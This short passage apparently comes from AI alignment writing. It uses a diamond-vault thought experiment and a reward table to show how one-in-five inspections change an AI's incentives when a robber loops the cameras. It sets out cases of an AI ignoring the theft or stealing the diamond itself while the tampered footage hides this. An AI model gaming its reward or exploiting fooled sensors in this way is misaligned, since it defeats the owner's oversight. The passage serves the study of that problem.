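Suppose a robber comes every night and loops the cameras, so the footage always shows the diamond in place. The owner inspects on one night in five and withholds the reward if the diamond is gone. Any diamond that disappears is replaced with a new one. An AI that loses the diamond on a share *d* of nights earns its reward on a share 1 − 0.2*d* of nights.

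| What the AI does | Diamond lost | Rewarded without inspections | Rewarded with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards the diamond, and stops nine robbers in ten | 10% | 100% | 98% |
| Ignores the robber | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Takes the diamond before the robber arrives | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Inspections give the AI the highest reward for guarding the diamond, and the owner doesn't need to know who looped the cameras. But an AI that negligently lets someone else take the diamond still gets the same reward as one that steals it, because an inspector would find an empty pedestal in both cases.
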